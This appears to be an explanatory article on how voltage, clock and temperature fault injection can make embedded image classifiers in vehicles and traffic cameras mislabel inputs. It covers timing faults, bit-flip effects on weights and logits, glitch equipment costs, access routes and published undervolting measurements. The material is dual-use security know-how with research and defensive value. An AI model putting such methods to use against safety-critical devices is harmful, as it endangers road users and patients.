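# Voltage and temperature tampering as a risk to neural-network classifiers in vehicles, city systems and health devices

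## How an embedded classifier can be attacked through its power supply or temperature

An embedded classifier is a neural network that runs on a chip inside a device and sorts the device's sensor data into classes. Cars use such classifiers to read road signs, cities use them in traffic cameras, and some health devices use them to sort heartbeats. The chip computes correctly only while its supply voltage, clock speed and temperature stay within a certain range. Someone who pushes it outside that range can cause a fault, which is a wrong value or a skipped step in the hardware's computation, and the network may then misclassify a clear picture. Fault injection means causing such faults deliberately, whether to test a device or to subvert it.

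### From the camera to the label

A car approaching a stop sign may use a windshield camera to recognize it. Such cameras are common. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports them in at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States, based on the brands' websites and manuals.

The image sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. An image signal processor, a circuit that corrects colour and reduces noise, then passes the grid to the network. A typical layer of the network multiplies small patches of the grid by weights, which are numbers fixed during training, and adds up the products. A simple function then transforms each sum. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The results, called activations, are intermediate values specific to this image, and they become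 the input of the next layer.

The last layer gives each class a raw score, its logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. Many networks also convert the logits to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the logits are 6 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Softmax turns them into roughly 88%, 12% and 1%. A fault changes the label only if it gives another class a higher logit than "stop", which means closing a gap of at least 2. One complete run, from new image to label, is called an inference.

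### Where the numbers sit and why the chip has limits

The weights are kept in permanent storage while the device is off. When it starts, the software copies them into working memory, and from there they move in portions to small, fast memory next to the arithmetic circuits. According to SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion*, the driving chip that Tesla has shipped since February 2023 has three neural cores, each with 32 MiB of fast memory for weights and activations. In each clock cycle, 256 bytes of activations and 128 bytes of weights move from this memory into the multiplying circuits. In Tesla's earlier chip, according to the design-software company Cadence, each neural accelerator has a grid of 96 by 96 multipliers and runs at more than 2 GHz, which amounts to 9,216 multiplications in less than half a nanosecond.

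The effect of a fault depends on which of these places it hits. Breier and Hou (2022) note in *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* that an error in a register, the chip's most short-lived storage, has only a brief effect, while an error in fast memory generally lasts longer and one in permanent storage changes the program itself. In a classifier, a wrong weight can spoil the results for every image until the device reloads the model, whereas a wrong activation spoils the result for only one.

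Chips have limits on voltage, clock speed and temperature because signals must pass through a chain of transistors and settle between two ticks of the clock. A lower voltage slows the transistors, a change in temperature shifts their speed, and a faster clock leaves them less time. If the next tick comes before the signals settle, the circuit stores whatever value is there. Manufacturers therefore rate a chip with a guardband, a safety margin between the rated voltage and the lowest voltage at which the chip still computes correctly.

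For the Jetson Orin NX, a small computer module for cameras and robots, NVIDIA (2026) lists an input of 5 to 20 volts, a silicon temperature of −25 to 105 °C, and a top graphics clock of 918 MHz in the larger version's standard modes. At 99 °C the module slows itself down. Heat therefore first reduces the number of images such a device classifies per second, and causes wrong labels only later, if at all. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Series and Jetson Orin Nano Series Thermal Design Guide* also provides for shutting the chip down at a set temperature.

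Outdoor equipment can run close to these limits even without an attacker. In *Inquiry About Acceptable Operating Temperature for Jetson Orin NX*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone planning a traffic camera for a tropical climate such as Vietnam's asks how hot the enclosure may get. The reply states, in part, that this module has no industrial-grade version. NVIDIA's *Step into the Future of Industrial-Grade Edge AI* describes a sturdier related module, rated for −40 to 85 °C, whose memory has error-correcting code (extra stored bits used to detect and repair some errors).

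### How it differs from altered signs, hacked software and accidents

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a correctly working network misreads it. In the classic demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), researchers stuck black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got the wrong label they had chosen in 100% of laboratory images and 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. A voltage or temperature fault instead makes the chip miscalculate on an unaltered image, so running the same frame again on an undisturbed chip gives the right label. An investigator who replays the camera's recording after a crash may therefore find no error.

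A software intrusion changes the program or the model through a bug, a stolen password or a forged update, and it usually leaves an altered file behind. Fault injection can leave every file unchanged. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) stress that none of the physical methods requires a change to the software. The two kinds of attack can overlap, though. An attacker can use a glitch, a brief and deliberate disturbance of the supply voltage or the clock, to skip a security check and then install his own software. On some devices software sets the voltage, so a software intrusion could also be used to inject a fault.

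The same physical faults can also occur by accident. *SoK* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an introductory survey of the field, describes an election computer that counted 4,096 extra votes and attributes the error to a cosmic ray. (4,096 is 2 to the power of 12, an amount that one flipped bit can add to a count.) A worn-out power supply or a cabinet heated by the summer sun can also cause errors. An attacker, however, can choose when to cause a fault and can try repeatedly, so the failure rates that engineers calculate for random faults do not cover deliberate attacks.

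### Where the claim comes from

The warning about cars and cities goes back to *DeepLaser* (2018), in which Breier, Hou and colleagues began with smart cities and self-driving cars and argued that small networked computers are now in many places where people can physically reach them. Their experiment used a laser on a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer, mounted on a hobbyist's board. They did not test tampering with the power supply, but one sentence of their abstract says that in real applications attackers could cause faults by "simpler means (such as altering the supply voltage)". Their conclusion is much more cautious than their introduction. In it, they say it is unclear what would happen if someone aimed such an attack at an autonomous vehicle, and they leave voltage, clock and electromagnetic methods to future work.

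*Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks* (Hou, Breier and colleagues, 2019) names autonomous vehicles and health systems, and warns about places where an attacker could tamper with "environmental parameters" and make a device unstable. That phrase is broad enough to cover both heat and voltage, but the tests used a laser on an embedded device. *Physical Security of Deep Learning on Edge Devices*, a later paper from the same group, also used a laser on an embedded device, and mentions healthcare, transportation and smart grids.

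Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 study tested a vehicle, a city system or a health device. The warning about such systems was a reasonable extrapolation, because low-voltage chips fail in much the same way whatever program they run. It was still an extrapolation in July 2026, when Hommes and colleagues tabulated the physical fault attacks on neural networks, with 17 entries for earlier work. The targets in their table are microcontrollers, FPGAs (chips whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture) and one USB accelerator stick. They attacked a microcontroller that classified handwritten digits and small photographs, though they write that their method could make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit of the attacker's choice.

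### Who can get at the chip

The equipment for these attacks is fairly cheap, and access to the target device is harder to get. Breier and Hou found that attackers can cause faults in most common processor families with equipment that often costs less than a thousand dollars, and Liu and colleagues put the tools for voltage and clock glitches at 50 to 600 dollars.

Owners have the most physical access to a device. They can open the case, attach wires, and ruin a unit or two while they learn, but they usually have no reason to make their own car misread a stop sign. *Artificial Neural Networks and Fault Injection Attacks* (2020) lists the motives for physical attacks on AI hardware as reaching stored assets, piracy, unauthorised access to services, and disruption. The first three fit an owner far better than the last. The glitching cases that Liu and colleagues collect from outside the laboratory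 include a game console and a satellite internet terminal, both of which an attacker can buy and take apart at home.

A passer-by with a few minutes at a street cabinet may well want to disrupt a traffic camera, and can cut its power, block its vents or warm the box. Reaching the chip's own voltage is harder. Breier and Hou point out that a voltage glitch requires access to the device's supply line. A module that accepts 5 to 20 volts also has regulators between the cabinet's wiring and the chip, so a sag in the cabinet's supply will mostly do nothing or switch the camera off. Electromagnetic fault injection, which uses a magnetic pulse from a coil, needs no wired connection, but the coil has to be close to the chip. Hommes and colleagues consider physical access a fair assumption for devices in open places, and they let their attacker practise beforehand on an identical board. Practice shortens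 the time needed at the cabinet, but the attacker still has to open it.

Workshops and suppliers have hours with the device and a legitimate reason to open it. They could leave extra hardware that acts later, on the road, when nobody is near the car. A supplier could also tamper with the model. Hommes and colleagues assume such an attacker, who plants a hidden reaction in the network during training or distribution, so that the model behaves normally until a particular fault triggers the wrong label. But an attacker with this much access has easier options, which weakens the case for worrying about voltage. Someone who can rebuild a car's computer can also loosen a camera cable or replace the software, and fault injection appeals to him mainly because it is harder to discover afterwards.

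An attacker may not need physical access to the device, because modern chips let software change their clock speed and voltage to save energy. NVIDIA's *Jetson Orin NX Series and Jetson AGX Orin Series* describes how this works on its modules. A program requests a new clock speed, a driver checks the request against thermal and electrical limits, and hardware and firmware manage the voltage. Someone who gets past the checks can disturb the chip remotely. Breier and Hou cite an attack that forced a phone's processor beyond its recommended limits in this way. However, changing power settings normally requires high privileges, and a person who has them can often alter the classifier directly.

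### Five conditions that must all hold

Tampering leads to harm only if each of these is true at the same time:

1. The attacker has access, whether to the supply line, to the air around the device or to its power settings.
2. The disturbance reaches the chip. Regulators and capacitors on the circuit board smooth out changes in the supply, cooling carries off heat, and some products watch for tampering: NVIDIA lists clock, voltage and temperature monitors among the Jetson module's protections against physical attack.
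3. The disturbance causes a fault. Within the guardband nothing happens. Beyond it, low voltage affects the whole chip at once, which is why Liu and colleagues describe it as cheap and easy but hard to aim.
4. The fault produces a wrong label, and not a crash or no effect. When Breier and colleagues hit the softmax step in 2018, for instance, they got either no output or invalid values, and never a usable wrong label. The dangerous result is a silent error, a wrong output that triggers no crash or alarm.
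5. The wrong label leads to a harmful action that nothing stops. A driver may brake anyway, and a traffic camera that misreads a sign or a vehicle may only spoil a statistic.

The last condition is easy to underrate. Wang and colleagues tried known sticker attacks on four car models on sale in the United States, and 28 of their 30 combinations of sign, method and vehicle had no effect. One likely reason is that once the car detects a sign, it keeps the sign and its position in memory until it has driven past. An attacker who wants to hide a stop sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, whereas a single success can be enough to make the car register a sign that is not there. Wang and colleagues used stickers, but the memory comes after the classifier and should treat a wrong label caused by a fault the same way. One bad frame would then rarely erase a real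 stop sign, though it might create a false one.

Repeated attempts help an attacker more in settings that allow time for them. Liu and colleagues give a rough success rate of 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in fifty would be 1 − 0.986⁵⁰, or about 51%. Fifty attempts on a console on a workbench would take an afternoon at most. A car passes a given stop sign in a few seconds, however, and any attempt that resets the computer may use up the remaining time.

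## How a change in voltage or temperature becomes a wrong label

A change in supply voltage or temperature can corrupt a classifier's numbers in two ways. A signal inside the chip can arrive too late, so the chip stores the wrong result of a calculation, or a memory cell can lose its value. The error can change the label only if the rest of the network doesn't cancel it out.

### The time limit on every calculation

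Between two registers lies a block of logic gates, such as an adder. The first register releases its number at one tick of the clock, and the gates' result must reach the second register before the next. Liu and colleagues state the condition for a correct result as an inequality:

clock period > register delay + longest logic delay + setup time − clock skew

The register delay is the time the first register takes to output its number. The setup time is the short interval before the tick during which the second register's input must be steady. The skew is the difference between when the tick reaches the two registers. Engineers call a breach of the condition a timing violation.

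A chip that runs at 1 GHz has a clock period of 1 nanosecond. If the register delay is 0.05 ns, the longest logic delay 0.80 ns, the setup time 0.05 ns and the skew zero, the total is 0.90 ns, which leaves 0.10 ns to spare. Anything that lengthens these times by more than about 11% causes a timing violation, and so does a clock tick that comes 0.15 ns early. For this reason Liu and colleagues treat voltage and clock glitches as one method, and they cite experiments in which both produced identical faults. Even a brief voltage surge can cause a violation, because although the higher voltage speeds the gates up, the supply then oscillates and dips below its normal level.

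A late signal does not always leave a wrong bit, because the old value may equal the new one. If the signal changes just as the clock ticks, the register can hover between 0 and 1 before it settles. Liu and colleagues compare this state, called metastability, to a ball on a hilltop that may roll down either side. The same glitch on the same camera frame can therefore give different results on two attempts.

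### Why a small drop in voltage costs so much speed

Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, give the usual approximation for how long a gate takes to switch:

delay ∝ V / (V − Vt)^α

V is the supply voltage, and Vt is the threshold voltage, at which a transistor starts to conduct properly. The exponent α depends on the manufacturing process and is typically between 1 and 2. The excess of V over Vt drives the transistor, and when V falls, this excess shrinks by a much larger percentage than V does.

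With Vt = 0.35 V and α = 1.3, the expression is 0.85/0.50^1.3 = 2.09 at a supply of 0.85 V and 0.57/0.22^1.3 = 4.08 at 0.57 V. Cutting the voltage by a third therefore nearly doubles the delay. The table applies the law to the 0.90 ns path above, assuming that the chip's rated voltage is 0.85 V and that all delays grow by the same factor.

| Supply voltage | Delay compared with 0.85 V | Fastest clock without errors |
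|---|---|---|
| 0.85 V | 1.00 | 1.11 GHz |
| 0.75 V | 1.18 | 0.94 GHz |
| 0.65 V | 1.49 | 0.75 GHz |
| 0.57 V | 1.95 | 0.57 GHz |
| 0.47 V | 3.54 | 0.31 GHz |

At 1 GHz this chip would start to make errors near 0.78 V, so its guardband is about 0.07 V. Slowing the clock enough would prevent these errors at any voltage in the table. A glitch is dangerous because it lowers the voltage while leaving the clock unchanged.

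Detailed simulations of a modern design show the same curve. In *Adapting DNNs to Embrace Voltage Scaling Induced Errors via Accumulation-Aware Quantization*, Maras, Chaidos and colleagues (2026) modelled an accelerator with 1,024 multipliers in a 2-nanometre process. Its highest safe clock was 2.8 GHz at 0.9 V, 2.1 GHz at 0.7 V, 1.3 GHz at 0.5 V and 0.6 GHz at 0.4 V. When they allowed for small manufacturing differences in the threshold voltage (Vt), the limits at 0.5 V and 0.4 V fell to 1.0 GHz and 0.4 GHz. These differences matter more at low voltage because Vt is then a larger fraction of V, and they imply that two boards of the same model may fail at different points.

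According to Omidi and colleagues, the probability of a fault grows roughly exponentially as the voltage approaches the lowest stable level. The critical region, in which the chip still runs but makes errors, is therefore narrow, and its position has to be measured on each chip.

### Heat can slow a transistor or speed it up

Heat changes two properties of a transistor, with opposite effects on its delay. Mobility, the ease with which charge moves through the silicon, falls as the temperature rises, which lengthens the delay. The threshold voltage also falls, which increases V − Vt and shortens the delay. *Loss Measurement of Low RDS Devices Through Thermal Modelling*, a 2023 paper on power transistors, describes a point at which the two effects cancel. At low control voltages the threshold effect is usually larger, so a hot transistor carries more current than a cold one.

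*Analysis of boundary point (break point) in Linear Delay Model* (2014) takes mobility to be proportional to absolute temperature raised to the power −2.4, and the threshold voltage to fall by 3 millivolts per degree. In the example above, heating a logic chip from 25 to 105 °C then lowers mobility by 43% and the threshold from 0.35 V to 0.11 V. At a supply voltage of 0.85 V, the hot chip is about 6% slower than the cold one, but at 0.57 V its delay is about a third shorter. Engineers call this reversal inverse temperature dependence, and it affects modern chips because they run at low voltages to save energy.

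The voltage at which the reversal begins depends heavily on the manufacturing process. With these coefficients it is about 0.79 V. If the threshold voltage fell by only 1 millivolt per degree, it would be about 0.50 V, and the chip would slow down when hot at both of the voltages just compared. Heat can still slow recent designs. *A Novel Thermal Network Model and Electro-Thermal Coupling Study* (2025) reports simulations of nanosheet transistors, the type now replacing older shapes in the most advanced chips, in which self-heating of 74 to 80 degrees lengthened the delay of a simple gate by 6.7%.

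The two effects are easier to separate in extreme cold. *Characterization of 0.18μm CMOS Ring Oscillator at Liquid Helium Temperature* (2019) examines a loop of gates whose oscillation frequency depends on their delay. At 4.2 degrees above absolute zero, the gates were slower than at room temperature, despite the higher mobility, because the threshold had risen. When an extra bias voltage compensated for that rise, the delay was 76% below the room-temperature value at a supply of 0.9 V and 48% below it at 1.8 V. The result supports the explanation, although cars and street cabinets don't get that cold.

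Heat is an unreliable way to cause timing errors. On some chips, heat increases the timing margin and cold reduces it. A chip that slows its clock when it overheats also gives its signals more time to arrive.

### Heat and the numbers in memory

Stored numbers fail differently, because DRAM, the usual working memory, holds each bit as a charge on a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row at regular intervals by reading and rewriting it. Heat speeds up the leakage, so if the interval stays the same, the weakest cells in a hot module can lose their bits before the next refresh. Whether a lost charge turns a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1 depends on how the manufacturer wired the cell.

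Flash memory, a common form of permanent storage, holds data by trapping charge inside transistors, which shifts the voltage at which each transistor switches on. The memory reads a cell by comparing that switching voltage with a fixed reference. Temperature also shifts the switching voltage, as it does in any transistor, so a cell written at one temperature can be misread at another. The stored value is still intact, and a later reading at normal temperature may be right. But if the misreading happens while the device starts up, the device loads the wrong weight into working memory, where it stays. Heat also makes trapped charge escape faster, which can change the stored value itself.

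### Late signals mostly spoil the large digits

Binary addition carries from right to left, so the leftmost bits of a sum, which are worth the most, settle last. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2023) note in *READ* that timing errors in neural-network accelerators usually affect the most significant bit. In the simulations by Maras and colleagues, the slowest part of the chip was the accumulator, the 24-bit register and adder that sum the products for one activation. Almost all errors fell in the accumulator's top seven bits when there were no manufacturing differences, but with large differences, errors began as low as the twelfth bit.

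The lowest of those top seven bits is worth 131,072 steps, while the largest product of two signed 8-bit numbers is 16,384. A single late carry can therefore distort a sum by at least eight times the most any one weight could contribute.

Errors also depend on the data, so an undervolted chip may process one frame correctly and make errors on the next. When a running total crosses zero, nearly all of its high bits change at once, because computers usually represent small negative numbers with a long run of leading ones. Zhang and colleagues found that timing errors closely followed these sign changes. They then reordered the multiplications to put the non-negative weights first, so that the total crossed zero at most once. This left the final sum unchanged and reduced the timing error rate by a factor of 7.8 on average.

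Even a small error rate can spoil many activations, because one activation may need thousands of multiplications. If each multiply-and-add step goes wrong with probability p, and the errors are independent, then an activation built from N steps is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. A layer that covers patches of 3 by 3 pixels across 256 channels has N = 2,304. An error rate of 1 in 100,000 spoils 2.3% of its activations, 1 in 10,000 spoils 21%, and 1 in 1,000 spoils 90%. A slight further drop in voltage can make a classifier with almost normal results useless.

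### What one wrong bit does to a number

The damage from a flipped bit depends on how the chip stores numbers. Networks in training usually use 32-bit floating point, a binary version of scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent (a power of two) and 23 bits, the mantissa, give the digits. The number 2.43, for example, is 2¹ × 1.215. Breier and colleagues showed in 2018 that flipping one exponent bit turns it into 622.08, because that bit adds 8 to the exponent and so multiplies the number by 2⁸, or 256. Flipping a higher exponent bit can change a number far more. *Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.15625 into about 5 × 10³⁷, while flipping a bit in the middle of the mantissa turns it into 0.15625828.

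Devices with little memory or power often use 8-bit integers instead. Each integer counts steps of a fixed size, from −128 to 127 if signed or from 0 to 255 if unsigned. The lowest bit is worth one step and the top bit 128 steps, so no single flip can move a number by more than half its range. If a step is 0.01, 0.30 is stored as 30 steps. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.31, and flipping the top bit of the signed number gives −0.98.

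Real chips flip some bits more often than others. Omidi and colleagues multiplied arrays of 32-bit numbers a billion times on an undervolted graphics card and compared the results bit by bit with those at normal voltage. Nearly all the flips were in the mantissa, and a trained network classified images almost exactly as well as before. This seems to contradict the rule that the large digits fail first, probably because the longest additions in floating-point hardware take place within the mantissa, while the exponent needs only a short one. The card was also kept at its lowest stable voltage, so the result does not cover a deeper glitch. For integer accumulators, simulations suggest that the large digits do fail first. Maras and colleagues found 4-bit weights no safer than 8-bit ones against timing errors, with nearly the same probability of a corrupted output.

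### From the wrong number to the wrong label

The stop sign with logits of 6 for "stop", 4 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield" shows when such an error matters. Suppose the last layer of an 8-bit network uses steps of 0.01 for weights, 0.02 for activations and 0.1 for logits. The weights and logits are signed, and the activations are unsigned.

One of the classifier's weights, 0.30, is multiplied by an activation of 2.0, adding 0.60 to the logit for "stop". If the weight's top bit flips, the contribution becomes −1.96 and the logit falls from 6.00 to 3.44. That is below the speed-limit logit of 4.00, so the classifier labels the sign a speed limit. The flip lowers the "stop" logit by 1.28 times the activation, so with an activation below about 1.56 the drop would have been smaller than the gap of 2 between the logits, and the label would have stayed "stop".

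A wrong activation feeds into every class's logit, so it can change the label only if it shifts some logits more than others. Suppose another activation of 0.40 enters "stop" with a weight of −0.50 and "speed limit" with a weight of 0.40. Flipping its top bit raises it to 2.96. This lowers the "stop" logit by 1.28 and raises the "speed limit" logit by about 1.02, enough to reverse their order. If the two weights had been equal, both logits would have moved by the same amount and the label would have stayed the same.

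| One bit flips in | Top bit, worth 128 steps | Lowest bit, worth 1 step |
|---|---|---|
| the weight of 0.30 | "stop" 3.44, "speed limit" 4.00: wrong label | "stop" 6.02, "speed limit" 4.00: right label |
| the activation of 0.40 | "stop" 4.72, "speed limit" 5.02: wrong label | "stop" 5.99, "speed limit" 4.01: right label |
| the logit for "stop" | "stop" −6.8, "speed limit" 4.0: wrong label | "stop" 6.1, "speed limit" 4.0: right label |

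A bit flip can also make the right answer more secure, depending on its direction. If the weight into "stop" had been −0.30, flipping its top bit would have changed it to 0.98 and had this effect. An attacker who wants a particular label has to raise its logit above all the others. In the example, flipping the bit worth 64 steps in the logit for "yield" would raise it from 1.0 to 7.4, which is enough. An untargeted attacker, who will accept any wrong label, only needs to lower the logit for "stop". Errors in earlier layers are harder to predict because each wrong value spreads into many later sums, and a single wrong weight in a convolution affects every part of the image that the filter passes over.

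### Damage from one flipped bit

Researchers could delete many of a neural network's weights, or add noise to them, with little loss, so for years they regarded these networks as tolerant of damage. *Terminal Brain Damage*, by Hong and colleagues, mentions an earlier test in which random errors in 2,600 of 2.5 million weights reduced an image classifier's accuracy by at most 5%. Hong and colleagues looked for the worst damage that flipping a single bit could do. In simulation, they flipped individual bits in the 32-bit weights of 19 image classifiers and measured accuracy after each flip. They tried every bit in the small networks, but in the largest they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 sampled weights.

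In most of the networks, between 40 and 50% of the weights contained a bit that, when flipped, reduced accuracy by more than 10% of its original value. All 19 networks had at least one weight for which the reduction exceeded 90%. In the five networks for which Hong and colleagues recorded the direction of the flips, every damaging flip turned a 0 into a 1. Most weights lie between −1 and 1, where the top exponent bit is 0. Changing that bit to 1 makes the weight extremely large, whereas changing an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can only shrink a weight.

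An attacker who cannot choose which bit to flip is much less likely to cause serious damage. In the VGG16 network, the top exponent bit was dangerous in 42% of the weights, but it is only one of each weight's 32 bits, so a random flip had roughly a 1.3% chance of hitting a dangerous bit. In two networks that read handwritten digits and one that recognized small photographs, some single flips also caused targeted errors, making the network mislabel one chosen picture as a chosen class while overall accuracy fell by less than 5%. Such errors would be much harder to notice than a collapse in accuracy.

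Hong and colleagues also simulated Rowhammer, an attack in which software repeatedly reads rows of DRAM until neighbouring cells lose their charge. They used bit-flip patterns recorded from 12 memory modules and let the flips land anywhere in the classifier's memory. On average, 15.6 of 25 attempts per module damaged the network, and only 6 of the 300 runs crashed the program. Because weights fill most of that memory, random corruption tends to produce silent errors.

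In a small digit classifier, using 8-bit weights reduced the share of weights vulnerable to a single bit flip from 49% to zero, judged by average accuracy over many pictures. One flip can still change the label of a picture with a narrow gap between its logits, as in the stop-sign example, and a physical disturbance may flip far more than one bit.

### Damage from two million flipped bits

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, tested that second possibility on hardware. They took four image classifiers, stored the weights of each as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers and as 8-bit and 4-bit integers, and loaded portions of up to 4 megabytes into a separate memory chip. They hit the chip with a single electromagnetic pulse, read the weights back, and ran the damaged network on an ordinary graphics card. This gave 352 damaged models. Each sorted 4,096 photographs into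 1,000 classes, where guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

On average, the pulse changed between 6.0 and 7.5% of the bits in the 4-megabyte window, with no large difference between formats. That is 2 to 2.5 million bits, far more than in the single-flip test. The table shows the percentage of correct labels when the damage hit the first, a middle or the last portion of the weights.

| Network and format | Undamaged | First portion | Middle portion | Last portion |
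|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 8-bit | 68.8 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 75.2 | 0.15 | 5.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit | 74.7 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 22.2 |
| VGG-11, 32-bit | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| VGG-11, 16-bit | 68.3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 62.8 |
| VGG-11, 8-bit | 68.2 | 0.15 | 68.1 | 54.1 |
| VGG-11, 4-bit | 68.2 | 0.07 | 65.0 | 20.2 |

The floating-point networks collapsed almost everywhere, for the reason *Terminal Brain Damage* had identified. Unlike integers, floating-point weights can become extremely large or invalid. Some grew to around 10³⁸, and about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in each portion became "not a number", a code for an invalid result that makes any sum that includes it invalid too.

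The abstract's figure of around 70% accuracy for VGG-11 with 8-bit weights holds only when the pulse hits the middle of the network, where one layer fills about 98 megabytes and a pulse alters only about 0.6% of its weights. The first layers are small enough to fit entirely within the pulse's window, and damage to them reduced every network in the table to guessing, in every format. In the 8-bit version of ResNet-18, a much smaller network, accuracy fell to 6.4% even in the best case. Small networks are the ones that fit into cheap devices, so the 8-bit format protects those devices less than the 70% figure suggests.

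Breier and colleagues attribute the resilience of integer weights to their limited range. They read many of the damaged bytes, which were all ones or ones with a final zero, as the largest possible weight. In the signed format they describe as typical, however, those bytes stand for −1 and −2, which are very close to zero. Part of the resilience may therefore come from this pulse, which set many weights close to zero when another disturbance might have pushed them to extremes. The experiment also bypassed the error correction and other memory safeguards that are often part of a system-on-chip (a single chip with processors, accelerators and memory controllers).

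### What absorbs a fault

Many numerical errors do not change the label. ReLU sets every negative sum to zero, so a fault that turns −3 into −50 has no effect. Hong and colleagues found that damage to negative weights in the middle layers did little harm. When they replaced ReLU in one small network with a function that lets negative values through, the share of vulnerable weights rose from 50% to 99%. ReLU does not stop large positive errors. A variant that also caps values at 6 reduced the vulnerable share in the network AlexNet from 47% to 3%, but it also lowered the network's accuracy when no weights were damaged.

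A fault can also affect ReLU itself. In the 2018 laser experiment, Breier and colleagues caused an instruction in the ReLU code to be skipped, which made the output zero for any input.

Pooling, a step that many networks use to shrink the image, also protects against errors. The most common form keeps only the largest activation in each small square. It discards an error in one of the smaller values unless the error makes that value the largest, so errors that make an activation too large can still reach the next layer. Omidi and colleagues suspect that repeated nonlinear steps and pooling explain why undervolting affected their deepest network least.

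The last protection against a wrong label is the gap between the two highest logits. This gap may be wide for a clear view of a stop sign but narrow when the sign is distant, dirty or half hidden, so a fault that leaves the label of the clear image unchanged can change the label of the harder one. Tests on clear photographs can therefore understate the risk on the road, where some important signs are hard to read.

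### How long the damage lasts

A wrong activation disappears when the next image arrives, because the network writes new activations over the old ones. With a 30-frame-per-second camera, this takes about a thirtieth of a second.

The network never rewrites its weights, so a wrong weight in working memory affects every frame until the device reloads the model. At 30 frames a second, that is 1,800 frames a minute. But if the chip fetches its weights again for each frame, an error in the fast memory beside the multipliers lasts for only one frame. A wrong bit in permanent storage remains even after a restart.

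Continuous undervolting leaves the stored weights intact, but the same slow adders can fail on every frame while the voltage stays low. Maras and colleagues expect these errors to recur steadily in accelerators because every multiplier in the grid repeats the same simple operation and so constantly uses its slowest paths. The errors stop once the voltage returns to normal.

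## Measurements of classifiers on chips outside their normal voltage or temperature

Researchers find the voltages at which a real chip starts to mislabel pictures by lowering the supply voltage a little, holding it there rather than trying to time a fault, running the classifier on test pictures and counting the correct labels. Most of them wanted to know how much of the guardband they could safely give up to save power, and were not studying attacks.

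### Five classifiers on three identical boards

Salami, Onural and colleagues (2020), in *An Experimental Study of Reduced-Voltage Operation in Modern FPGAs*, ran five image classifiers on three Xilinx ZCU102 development boards. Each board's FPGA is rated for 850 millivolts (mV). The networks used 8-bit integers. Each result is the average of ten runs, which hardly differed.

| Network | Classes | Layers | Size of weights | Correct labels at 850 mV |
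|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet | 10 | 6 | 8.7 MB | 86% |
| GoogleNet | 10 | 21 | 6.6 MB | 91% |
| AlexNet | 2 | 8 | 233.2 MB | 92.5% |
| ResNet50 | 1,000 | 50 | 102.5 MB | 68.8% |
| Inception | 1,000 | 22 | 107.3 MB | 65.1% |

The FPGA has one power supply for its memory blocks and another for the circuits that multiply, add and transfer numbers. Salami and colleagues concentrated on the second supply because its circuits used more than 99.9% of the chip's power. The memory that held the weights stayed at its normal voltage, so the errors arose during the calculation.

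No classifier lost accuracy until the voltage fell below about 570 mV, so the guardband was 280 mV, or 33% of the rated voltage. Accuracy then fell faster with each further step down through a critical region 30 mV wide. At about 540 mV the classifiers did no better than chance, and at any lower voltage the board stopped responding.

A slower clock removed the errors, which supports the explanation that signals were arriving late. At 565 mV, Salami and colleagues restored full accuracy by reducing the clock from 333 to 300 MHz, and at 540 mV they had to reduce it to 200 MHz. Because they changed the clock in steps of 25 MHz, the boards' loss of safe speed over those last 30 mV is known only to be between 32 and 40%. With the example values used earlier for the delay law, the loss would be only about 13%. The measured loss may be larger because the FPGA has a higher threshold voltage than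 the example, or because its internal supply sags when thousands of circuits switch at once.

### A small target for a crude attacker

A 30 mV window is 3.5% of the rated 850 mV. An attacker who aims for the middle of the window but can control the chip's voltage only to within ±5% of the rated value may end up anywhere in an 85 mV range. If every value in that range is equally likely, he hits the window about one time in three. Otherwise the classifier works normally or the board hangs. A hang can also be dangerous, but another computer in the vehicle can detect it more easily than a wrong label.

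Differences between boards make an attack harder. The voltage at which errors began varied by 31 mV among the three samples, about the width of the window, and the crash voltage varied by 18 mV. A setting that causes errors on one board may therefore have no effect on another of the same model. An attacker who practises on an identical board, as Hommes and colleagues assume, would still have to adjust the voltage on the target, which requires seeing the labels its classifier outputs.

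An attacker who keeps the voltage in the range where the chip makes errors without crashing still can't target the calculation that would turn "stop" into "speed limit", because all the arithmetic circuits share the lowered supply. Errors are occasional and silent near the top of this range, but as the voltage approaches the bottom, the labels become almost random, and a program that compares successive camera frames could detect them. Holding the voltage low therefore suits disruption better than targeted misclassification. A brief glitch is less constrained, because the voltage can dip below the crash level and recover before the chip hangs.

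The 30 mV figure is specific to this board. Salami and colleagues cite guardbands of 12 to 35% for processors, graphics chips and memory, and expect other FPGAs to behave much like theirs. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), a study of a finished accelerator on a USB stick, cautions that fault rates from FPGAs do not carry over directly to such chips. A car maker would therefore have to test the chips it uses.

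### Larger, pruned and lower-precision networks

ResNet50 and Inception lost more accuracy than the smaller networks at the same low voltage. Salami and colleagues link this to the two networks' larger number of weights. That explanation is doubtful because the table lists AlexNet with more than twice as many weights as either, yet they do not name it among the vulnerable networks. AlexNet also has an easier task. It only has to tell dogs from cats, so guessing gives it about 50% accuracy, while ResNet50 and Inception must choose among 1,000 classes. The networks differ in size, depth and task difficulty, and any of the three could explain the result.

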